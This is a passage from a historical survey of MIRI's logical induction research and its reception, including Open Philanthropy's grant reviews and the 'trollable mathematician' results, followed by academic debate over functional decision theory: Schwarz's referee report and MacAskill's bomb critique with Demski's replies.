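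This avoids the Löbian obstacle by not requiring certainty. For any computable function *f*, a logical inductor over PA learns to assign, by day *n*, probability near 1 to "no proof of a contradiction in PA has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols". It never becomes certain of the general claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. A logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions, so the theorem does not by itself show how an agent could approve a successor.

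### Running time and other limits

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It may have to test a vast number of candidate price lists to set a single day's prices, checking each list against every combination of truth and falsehood for the sentences traded. Forty sentences have about a trillion combinations. The paper does not give an exact running time because the time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices.

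Even if the algorithm ran faster, no program could calculate in general how long its beliefs would take to become accurate, and the same is true of every logical inductor. Suppose a computable function gave, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. A program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ and succeeds if φ is a theorem. The other looks for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the function gives for φ and ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or less. It succeeds if φ is not a theorem, because the limiting price of φ is then below 1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of a system like PA, so the function cannot exist.

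The theorems about learning ahead of proof hold only from some day onwards, and nobody can calculate in general which day that is. One therefore cannot stop a logical inductor on day 1,000 and rely on the probability it gives Goldbach's conjecture. Nor can the algorithm concentrate on that conjecture, because it has no mechanism for choosing what to work on next. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Its probabilities are market prices set by many traders, and the reasons for a given price are hard to identify.

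One of the seventeen properties comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who asked in 1964 that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees more of the law's instances confirmed. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can do this for every such law.

Logical induction has another gap, which matters for decision theory, in reasoning about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the proof of 1994, logic alone allows one to derive anything from that assumption. A logical inductor probably gives sensible answers in such cases before a proof appears, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it, because the probability of a refutable sentence goes to 0. A deterministic agent faces this kind of question when it considers what would happen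 if it took the $5 note, even though its own code makes it take the $10.

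## How outside readers received logical induction, 2016-2026

### Two blogs

*Logical Induction* became public in September 2016. On the 19th, Yuan (2016) explained it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the group blog n-Category Café, where professional mathematicians discuss research. He pointed out that mathematicians already use informal odds. For example, before anyone has tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable guess is that it has a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Yuan hoped that the theory would clarify arguments of this kind, such as Boklan and Conway's probabilistic case that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones. The next day a reader asked how the algorithm worked, and another, Oscar Cunningham, explained it correctly in three short paragraphs.

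Aaronson (2016) recommended the logical induction paper in his October post *Stuff That's Happened* to mathematicians, logicians, economists and anyone who wondered how a Bayesian could comfortably bet on Goldbach's conjecture. He was not entirely an outsider, since his 2013 essay had influenced the logical induction criterion and he is thanked in the paper. The post also covered the American election and several results in quantum computing, and only five of its 81 responses discussed logical induction.

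### Whether there was a problem to solve

One of the five came from the physicist Matt Leifer, who thought the paper addressed a "pseudo problem". On the usual reading of the Dutch book argument, a rational person never takes a bet that is certain to lose, and avoiding every such bet requires logical omniscience. Leifer preferred to say that a rational person never takes a bet that he *believes* is certain to lose. A mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can then bet on it without being irrational. Leifer accepted that this damages ordinary probability theory, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) would hold only for someone who believes that A and B exclude each other. He thought this was as it should be, since someone may be sure that the next car will be either red or green and then see a red car with green racing stripes.

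Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that Hacking had proposed something similar and that Eells had found its weakness. Leifer's rule penalises a reasoner only for contradicting what it already knows, so it gives the reasoner no incentive to find out more. The logical induction criterion also penalises a reasoner for missing a pattern if an efficient bookmaker could keep making money from it. Leifer did not answer. Benson-Tilsen had the stronger argument, since Leifer's rule cannot distinguish a good guess about a late digit of π from a bad one. But he conceded that the criterion "does not seem particularly Bayesian". He hoped that someone would eventually solve the problem with an easily computed prior, which the reasoner would update on the results of harder calculations.

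The philosopher David Corfield gave readers of the Café an example of why such updates matter. Suppose someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that if the height is set to 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. The area of a ring was never in doubt, so on the standard account this old evidence should change nothing. Yet most people would become more confident. Corfield's explanation is that the person has learned a new logical fact, namely that the formula passes this test. If F is "the formula is right" and A is "it gives the right answer for the ring", and a wrong formula that passes by luck has a probability of 0.1, then

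P(F | A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

Yuan agreed that the difficulty comes from assuming logical omniscience.

### Analogies between theorems

Corfield was less satisfied with what the paper offers working mathematicians. Its algorithm cannot concentrate on a chosen conjecture, and he thought how mathematicians arrive at a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture was among the most interesting questions in the field. Following George Pólya, he stressed analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, treated (sin *x*)/*x* like an ordinary polynomial and factorised it to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. The theorem that justifies this step came later, in a framework Euler did not have.

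Benson-Tilsen answered that a logical inductor does learn analogies of a certain kind. If a program can efficiently write down two lists of hard sentences, φ₁, φ₂, … and ψ₁, ψ₂, …, and φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false, the price of φₙ will come close to the price of ψₙ, except where the inductor has found something that predicts φₙ even better. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists that match one for one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, then offered a more general argument. If mathematicians have some mental procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably carry it out and trade on the guesses, so the inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate. This argument assumes that such a program is possible, guarantees good prices only in the long run, and doesn't identify the procedure. Yuan thought that identifying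 it was a question for cognitive science, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

Two better-known mathematicians pointed to other fields. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, but said it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes. In the last comment in the thread, Nate Soares asked Baez which direction he would like logical induction to take, and listed some open questions about games, decisions, and how to choose which calculations to run.

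### What went to referees

A much shorter version of the paper, on the problem of logical non-omniscience, passed review for the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). The full paper, about 130 pages with detailed proofs, circulated as a preprint, and no journal seems to have published it. An earlier paper on the Benford test went to a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2016.

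Many people have read the proofs, and anyone can check them, so the small amount of formal review is no reason to doubt the theorems. But a funder who wanted to know how good the work was could not rely on a journal's verdict, and blog comments were no substitute.

### The Open Philanthropy reviews

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had to judge MIRI's research for itself in 2016. It asked for MIRI's best results of the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff. Its four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and the machine learning researchers Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

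Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) made public the outside opinions on the three papers that had been published. Soares's reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), included the forecasts he had sent before the reviews began.

| Result | Outside reviewers | Judgement | Chance of a "good" outside review, as forecast by Soares |
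|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar | One | New and impressive, but without a worked application | 10% |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy | Two | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews | 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two | Reasonable mathematics of doubtful use | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two | Gaps in the proofs, little new | 8% |
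| Logical induction, not yet written up | None | Dewey and Christiano reviewed a presentation | No forecast |

The paper that did best concerned the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program for reasoning within HOL, a logic in which computers check proofs, about HOL's own proofs and about systems that check such proofs, to any chosen depth. Each extra level requires assuming that one more extremely large set exists. If *n* such sets are enough to prove a formula in the copy of HOL inside HOL, the formula is true provided that *n* + 1 exist. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The work was motivated by programs that update themselves, but the paper did not try the method on one.

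*Asymptotic Convergence* was one of the two lines of work that Garrabrant combined in logical induction. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem. For instance, the proof used a bound on the chance that a random quantity exceeds a fixed number, but replaced the fixed number with a random one. This is not valid in general, since the random number might be the quantity itself. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers called the result incorrect. After the review, he admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications, which MIRI added to the preprint. The paper had been public since April, but open access alone had not exposed these gaps as a reviewer who had agreed to read it closely did.

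### Speed and convergence

The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* raised objections about feasibility that also apply to logical induction. One noted that the running time of its algorithm is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), which has more than 300 digits when *n* = 10. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He wrote that "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" when compared with Solomonoff induction, the existing ideal of inductive reasoning, which predicts by weighing every possible program and cannot be carried out by any computer.

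The same reviewer asked how the probabilities would help someone who had to decide soon. After a short run, that person would need to know how close the current value was to the final one, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine this. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a closely related limit for logical inductors, so the objection is right on this point, and a better algorithm cannot fix the problem.

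An adviser to Open Philanthropy also objected that a method satisfying inductive coherence may be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct this with more computing time. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system with a fixed amount of computing time behaves reasonably. As an example of more promising work, the review mentioned double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go. Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI. He believed the real disagreement was about whether anyone could make a very capable system safe without first understanding the principles of its reasoning. He was much more pessimistic about this than the advisers were.

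Andrew Critch, who co-invented logical induction, later described its limits in similar terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which he wrote with David Krueger, notes that the theory places no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and does not give usable estimates of how much computation a task will take. A theory that did both could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results.

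### Two grants

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, and compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within twenty years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

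The lukewarm reviews were weak evidence either way, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. Soares thought that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting alone. He was interested in how the obvious methods for respecting logic and for learning patterns did not fit together.

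Logical induction does fit them together, but MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the outside reviews were being arranged. There was also no finished paper to send. So before the decision, no outside reviewer saw the result that MIRI considered its most impressive.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It gave two main reasons. It had made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher, whom it described as outstanding and interested in AI safety. It had previously found no comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a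 much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One favourable review is weak evidence of the theory's worth, but it had a large effect because so few qualified people had read the work.

### Misleading a reasoner with true statements

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski described an obstacle to the Bayesian solution that Benson-Tilsen hoped for. If a reasoner has a computable prior over logical sentences and updates by conditioning on each theorem it sees, a "troll" can push its beliefs up and down as far and as often as he likes by showing it only true theorems in a carefully chosen order.

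Take a sentence φ that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose that P(φ) = 0.5. To lower this, the troll looks for a theorem of the form φ → ψ for which P(ψ | φ) is at most 1/2. Learning the theorem eliminates the cases where φ is true and ψ is false. These make up at least half the probability of φ, and the probability of ¬φ loses nothing:

P(φ | φ → ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / (P(¬φ) + P(φ and ψ)).

If P(ψ | φ) is exactly 1/2, the probability of φ becomes 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. A second theorem of this kind lowers it to 1/5 and a third to 1/9, because each one halves the odds of φ. Theorems of the form ¬φ → ψ have the opposite effect. Ten of them would then raise the probability from 1/9 to above 0.99, and the troll can reverse direction again whenever he wants.

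He never runs out of suitable theorems. If he did, the reasoner's probabilities given φ would be above 1/2 for every sentence that follows from φ and below 1/2 for every sentence that φ rules out. No program can separate the two this way, for the same reason that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes.

Logical inductors avoid the endless swings because their prices converge no matter which deductive process supplies the theorems, but they do this without conditioning a fixed prior. Demski also showed that conditioning on "φ has a proof" instead of φ does not help a Bayesian, and he left open whether some other extra information would.

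*An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat found a way to update on theorems that stops anyone from driving the reasoner's beliefs up and down forever by choosing the order in which it sees them. In his prior, the reasoner imagines someone drawing sentences at random. Each sentence S has a fixed positive chance μ(S) of being drawn, and the chances add up to 1. If a sentence contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the person discards it and draws again. P(φ) is the chance that the draws eventually settle φ as true. When the reasoner sees a theorem, it conditions both on the theorem being true and on it being the next sentence drawn.

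As long as the sentences drawn so far neither prove nor disprove φ, the next draw has at least a μ(φ) chance of being φ. P(φ) therefore cannot fall below μ(φ), and for the same reason it cannot rise above 1 − μ(¬φ). The troll can still show the reasoner φ → ψ, but he can no longer keep halving the odds of φ.

The probability also converges. The chance that *k* further draws leave φ unsettled is at most (1 − μ(φ) − μ(¬φ))ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0, so one can calculate P(φ) as closely as one likes from finite runs of draws. A new theorem can rule out some of these runs, but no run becomes possible again once it is ruled out. The probabilities of the runs therefore converge, and so does P(φ).

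A commenter on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* pointed out that this protection is uneven. Since the chances μ(S) add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 0.01. One can keep the probabilities of a few important sentences within reasonable limits, but the probabilities of nearly all the others could still swing between 0.01 and 0.99 before they settle. This is awkward when infinitely many sentences matter equally. Eisenstat's result therefore shows that a Bayesian can avoid endless manipulation, but a troll can still do a good deal of harm with a finite number of theorems.

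Eisenstat answered a question that Demski had stated publicly. But both had already become connected to MIRI through MIRIx groups, so Eisenstat was not a stranger picking up the problem from a published paper.

### From betting to acting

John Wentworth studied the market interpretation of logical induction. His universality result is that any logical inductor can be represented as a market, whatever method produces its prices.

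*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), by two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and one at MIRI, was a more ambitious extension that applied the idea of competition to choices. Like the 2017 version of logical induction, it appeared at TARK. It starts from the observation that a logically omniscient agent runs into contradictions when its environment contains a description of the agent, as happens in any game where the other players predict it.

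In their theory, an agent faces a long series of decisions. Competing hypotheses each recommend an action and promise a reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards.

Such an agent might repeatedly choose between a $5 note and a $10 note and habitually take the $5. A simple hypothesis recommends the other note and promises $10. The agent has to test this hypothesis from time to time, and because it then receives the $10, it has to change its habit. These tests would also expose a misleading proof that the $10 note is worth nothing, which could go untested in the five-and-ten problem. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box can likewise promise close to $1,000,000 and be right, as long as the predictor foresees the agent's tests as accurately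 as its other choices.

Under this theory, the agent does not need to work out what would follow if a false statement were true, because it learns what an action leads to by sometimes taking it. This works less well when a choice comes only once or a bad test would be fatal, and the guarantees again concern the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a "folk theorem" about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against one another. In game theory, folk theorems show that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, including cooperative ones, so the theory does not by itself determine how two rational agents will play.

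## Functional decision theory and academic philosophers, 2017-2026

In 2017 MIRI released two papers that recast LessWrong's decision theories for academic philosophers under the name functional decision theory (FDT). A journal rejected the first, and one of its referees made his report public. The second, which Soares wrote with a professional philosopher, appeared in one of the most respected philosophy journals. Most of the argument about the theory took place on blogs, where it was still going on in the summer of 2026.

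### The rule

FDT starts from the idea that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, and that other people or machines may compute the same function. The agent should choose the output with the best expected result, supposing that the function returns it wherever anyone computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this with CDT using a notation that Judea Pearl devised for cause and effect. In Pearl's notation, do(X = *a*) means setting X to *a* and recalculating only what depends on X. If V is the value of the outcome, E its expected value and *x* what the agent has observed, the two rules are:

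- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Observation = *x*).
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)).

FDT(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision function on input *x*. As in timeless decision theory, the agent imagines this output changing together with every copy and accurate prediction of it. As in updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent uses observations only to tell which output it is choosing, whereas a CDT agent uses them to rule out possibilities.

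In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT again treats the twin's move as fixed, here with a probability *q* of cooperating, while FDT compares only the two cases in which both players make the same move.

In the paper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the fare is $1,000, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver judges a promise correctly 99% of the time. Once in the city, a CDT agent ignores the possibility of being left in the desert, but an FDT agent still counts it. The FDT agent expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 if its function returns "pay", and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it returns "refuse".

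In the blackmail case, a blackmailer has written a program that, once started, will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. The secret would ruin her too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay. An FDT agent that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one that would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average.

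| Case | Values under CDT | Values under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | cooperate: $1,000,000 × *q*; defect: $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 | cooperate: $1,000,000; defect: $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker, already in the city | pay: −$1,000; refuse: $0 | pay: −$10,990; refuse: −$990,000 |
| Blackmail, letter in hand | pay: −$1,000; refuse: −$1,000,000 | pay: −$1,000; refuse: −$900 |

The FDT agent refuses the blackmailer even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that she has made one of her rare mistakes and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which it pays, but they must mean 0.11%.)

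To apply the formula, the agent needs a graph of everything that depends on its function's output, and nobody knows how to construct one in general, as with timeless decision theory. The agent has to work out what would follow if its function returned something other than what it does return, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider it a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

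### A referee's report

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a philosophy journal. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revision. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports. He made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why their theory had such difficulty gaining acceptance within it. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in clarity, argument and knowledge of the literature. He denied that the editors had rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

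Schwarz's first complaint was that the paper confuses what you would get if you chose an act with what you would get if *FDT recommended* it. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the one that might have held the million is empty. The natural view is that you would get nothing by taking only that box, but Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if you would get a million. They should have asked the second question instead. The difference is easy to see in the blackmail case, where an FDT agent evaluates refusing mostly by considering situations in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz was right about this, but fixing it doesn't require changing the theory, because the formula already refers to the function's output and not to the act.

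The second complaint is more fundamental and resembles the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. If FDT agents treat a false supposition as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, they can derive anything from the supposition that FDT recommends two boxes, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Schwarz also asked whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer in one problem can assume that FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. If not, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

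Schwarz wondered why the agent could not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility. That would work for predictors, whose forecasts depend on the kind of agent they are examining. It is less clear that this would work for the twin, since one twin's character does not depend on the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single account of both cases, so they need the impossible supposition.

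### Paying one dollar

Schwarz separated his reasons for advising against publication from his reasons for thinking the theory false. He wrote that he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads, and that this is no reason to reject them. His main reason for thinking FDT false was a simpler blackmail case. Someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, you should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asked how that is "even relevant" when you are already being blackmailed.

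The first reply, in January 2019, was that the situations in which FDT agents do badly are logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed someone who refuses. Schwarz answered that his predictors were very reliable but not perfect. In 2022 another commenter objected that in that case FDT does allow the agent to pay if the demand is small enough. This is true at some error rates. If ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly blackmails fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz agreed that it depends on the error rate, but pointed out that the rate can be low enough for the agent to refuse. The example therefore still works, but only with a sufficiently low error rate. His post now describes the blackmailer as "not infallible, but extremely reliable", and the last three words are missing from the commenter's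 quotation of the passage.

A LessWrong user called dxu gave a bolder answer on an open thread in January 2019. The person holding the letter might be real or might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and the decision whether to pay settles which. LessWrong readers thought highly of this comment. Schwarz answered it in May 2020, after a reader brought it to his blog. He wrote that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He saw what dxu probably meant but found no argument for why it should affect a rational choice. The comment restates FDT vividly, but it gives people who don't already accept the theory no reason to do so.

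Schwarz conceded that, in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he didn't think this made FDT the right theory of choice. He would build a successful agent by using CDT and changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. In 2022 a commenter complained that this approach gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. Schwarz admitted that changing the agent's desires doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but he thought such problems practically never arise.

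He also described a case in which he thought FDT agents have much worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant chance *s* that the man would never have been born. Let *v* be the value he places on existing and *m* the cost of being miserable. Under FDT, having children is worth *v* − *m* and not having them is worth (1 − *s*) × *v*, so he should have children whenever *s* × *v* is greater than *m*.

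Commenters replied that the story contradicts itself. They argued that the father would have had the same reason to have a child, as would the grandfather, and so on back to some ancestor whose existence did not depend on the choice and who would have remained childless. But Schwarz's man is not certain that his father faced the same choice, so the story does not require an endless line of ancestors. Like the blackmail case, it raises the question of whether a person should still take into account a danger he knows he has escaped.

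The comments were mixed. One described Fred, who gets $20 from Alice for walking her dog. Later she asks for $9 back. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice had read the FDT paper before she paid, and would have given Fred only $10 if she had worked out that FDT tells him to refuse. FDT therefore tells him to return the $9, because he ends up with $11 instead of $10, even though he already has the full $20. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but without the million dollars that may make greed look foolish.

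The same commenter also raised a problem for CDT. In the version Schwarz worked out, three pilots with the same training and data vote on whether to fly on or divert, and the majority decides. A single vote matters only if the other two disagree. Disagreement suggests that something is wrong with one of the pilots, which would make diverting safer. CDT therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz called this perplexing "at first glance" and noted that this Newcomb-type problem would be fairly easy to set up. He had written earlier that such problems hardly ever occur, so this example changed his view more than the direct defences of FDT had.

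### The bomb

In September 2019 the moral philosopher William MacAskill posted a longer attack, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, on LessWrong itself. Carl Shulman had suggested this as a quick way to find out why LessWrong readers and academic decision theorists disagreed. MacAskill (2019) starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone certain of what each available act will bring should choose the one with the best result. In his main example, functional decision theory violates this principle.

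You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

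FDT recommends Left. Suppose that avoiding the fire is worth *B* dollars to you. If your function returns "Right", you lose $100. If it returns "Left", the simulation almost certainly returned "Left" too, and you burn only if the predictor made a mistake, so your expected loss is *B* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars. Left is therefore better under FDT unless *B* exceeds 10²⁶. MacAskill thought this much harder to believe than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

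Abram Demski had commented on a draft and replied at length under the published post. He argued that someone who follows FDT has odds of a trillion trillion to one of saving $100, and that the person facing the bomb is like a gambler who complains about an excellent bet after losing it. He proposed judging a decision theory by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objected that, by this standard, someone who once expected to like avocado would choose an avocado sandwich even after tasting both avocado and hummus and finding that he prefers hummus. Demski answered that the agent chooses a rule that maps what it learns to what it does, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" scores better in advance than "always eat avocado". In most situations, acting on such a rule is the same as learning from evidence. They differ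 only when other events depend on the rule, as they do in the bomb problem.

Someone at MIRI who had edited the paper by Levinstein and Soares replied with another example. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin toss in which you win two dollars or lose one, but she will pay you only if she predicts that you would pay her after losing. The bet is worth half a dollar on average to someone who would pay. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you will refuse to pay once you have lost, so she will never pay you. Others pointed out that the principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, if his predictions are never wrong. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to call some very profitable habits irrational, at least at the moment they require payment.

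MacAskill accepted something close to this. He thought one could use CDT to evaluate characters as well as acts, and that it may be right to become a person who keeps promises and cooperates even though a particular act of cooperation is wrong. Demski wanted the levels to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy consists of the best acts. He noted that agents using CDT or EDT would often choose to install FDT for later problems, while agents using FDT would choose to keep it. They still disagreed about the bomb. Before the prediction, everyone would rather be a person who takes Left. Afterwards, MacAskill thinks you should act on the fact that you can see the bomb, while Demski thinks you should act on the odds from before you saw it.

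Some commenters tried to make the recommendation less shocking. One attributed the shock to the death by fire, since people judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. With an error rate of 1%, Left would then cost $10 on average and Right would cost $100. But FDT still tells someone who can see the fine in Left to choose Left and lose $900 more than necessary, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

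A commenter who knew UDT well asked what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, then seeing one proves you are real and the predictor was wrong, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, you cannot tell which you are. A selfish person would reason that a simulation has nothing to lose, while a real person who takes Left will burn, so Right is better. UDT cannot represent this preference, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking any of the people in them as "me". The commenter was defending the same family of theories, but conceded more here than most of the thread did. They thought this might not matter for designing an AI, which need not be selfish in this sense, but that it was a real problem for a theory of how people should choose.

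### What counts as the same algorithm

MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. In his example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Nobody else is running the player's algorithm, so FDT treats the correlation as a coincidence and recommends taking both boxes. Several commenters thought this was the right answer, because giving up the $1,000 would not change a player's nationality. One added that even EDT might agree. If the predictor goes only by nationality and the player knows his own, he learns nothing new about the contents by taking one box. This reply largely defeats the example. Demski was still uneasy, because he thought FDT recommends two boxes too often.

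MacAskill's other example was a pair of calculators that look alike, except that the second, which is foreign, displays a minus sign wherever the first has none and omits it wherever the first has one. If the sign has its usual meaning, the two calculators are running different algorithms, but if it marks a positive number in that foreign country, they are running the same one. MacAskill holds that no physical fact determines which description is correct. So whether a predictor has run your algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT gives no definite advice until someone chooses an interpretation.

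One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of the first can be translated into an output of the second, and that this is all FDT needs. If your simulation answers in French, you can still match "one box" with "une boîte", because those answers determine how much money you get. This reply works for the calculators, but MacAskill had also raised a harder case. On most accounts of physical computation, very many things compute very many functions at once. If some process in the American economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some translation, an agent that imagined FDT giving another answer would have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agreed that a successful account must not have this consequence, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one.

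MacAskill had also repeated Schwarz's worry that no ordinary probability function can represent impossible suppositions, since such functions assume logical omniscience. Demski answered that logical inductors don't assume this and still have many of the virtues of probabilities, but he admitted that they had so far produced only something closer to EDT than to FDT. He said the difficulty would seem damning to him if some other theory could avoid it, but he argued that none could. He reasoned that physics is mathematics, so even CDT requires asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. Demski withdrew this argument after someone replied that one can describe a physical system by its state and its laws, and then ask a perfectly definite question about what would happen if its state suddenly changed.

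His withdrawal removed the main reason he had given for thinking that FDT's biggest gap was a problem for every decision theory. He still thought EDT would run into trouble when agents can prove things about their own actions, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Demski also explained that MIRI had meant "FDT" as an umbrella term and left it vague partly on purpose. He preferred to defend UDT in single-player games, where one can calculate the best policy exactly. There he could define what it means to get the most utility, and he agreed that the FDT paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining this. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed only that FDT appeared to do best in "fair" problems, where only behaviour matters, much as Yudkowsky had claimed for timeless decision theory in 2009. They could not define fairness. If a problem punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent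 always loses, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

The change from FDT to UDT made the debate more exact, but it left the two sides discussing different theories. MacAskill had criticised a published paper and warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments. His post responds to some of what Demski wrote about the draft, so the private exchange beforehand had more back-and-forth than the public one.

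### The paper that reached a journal

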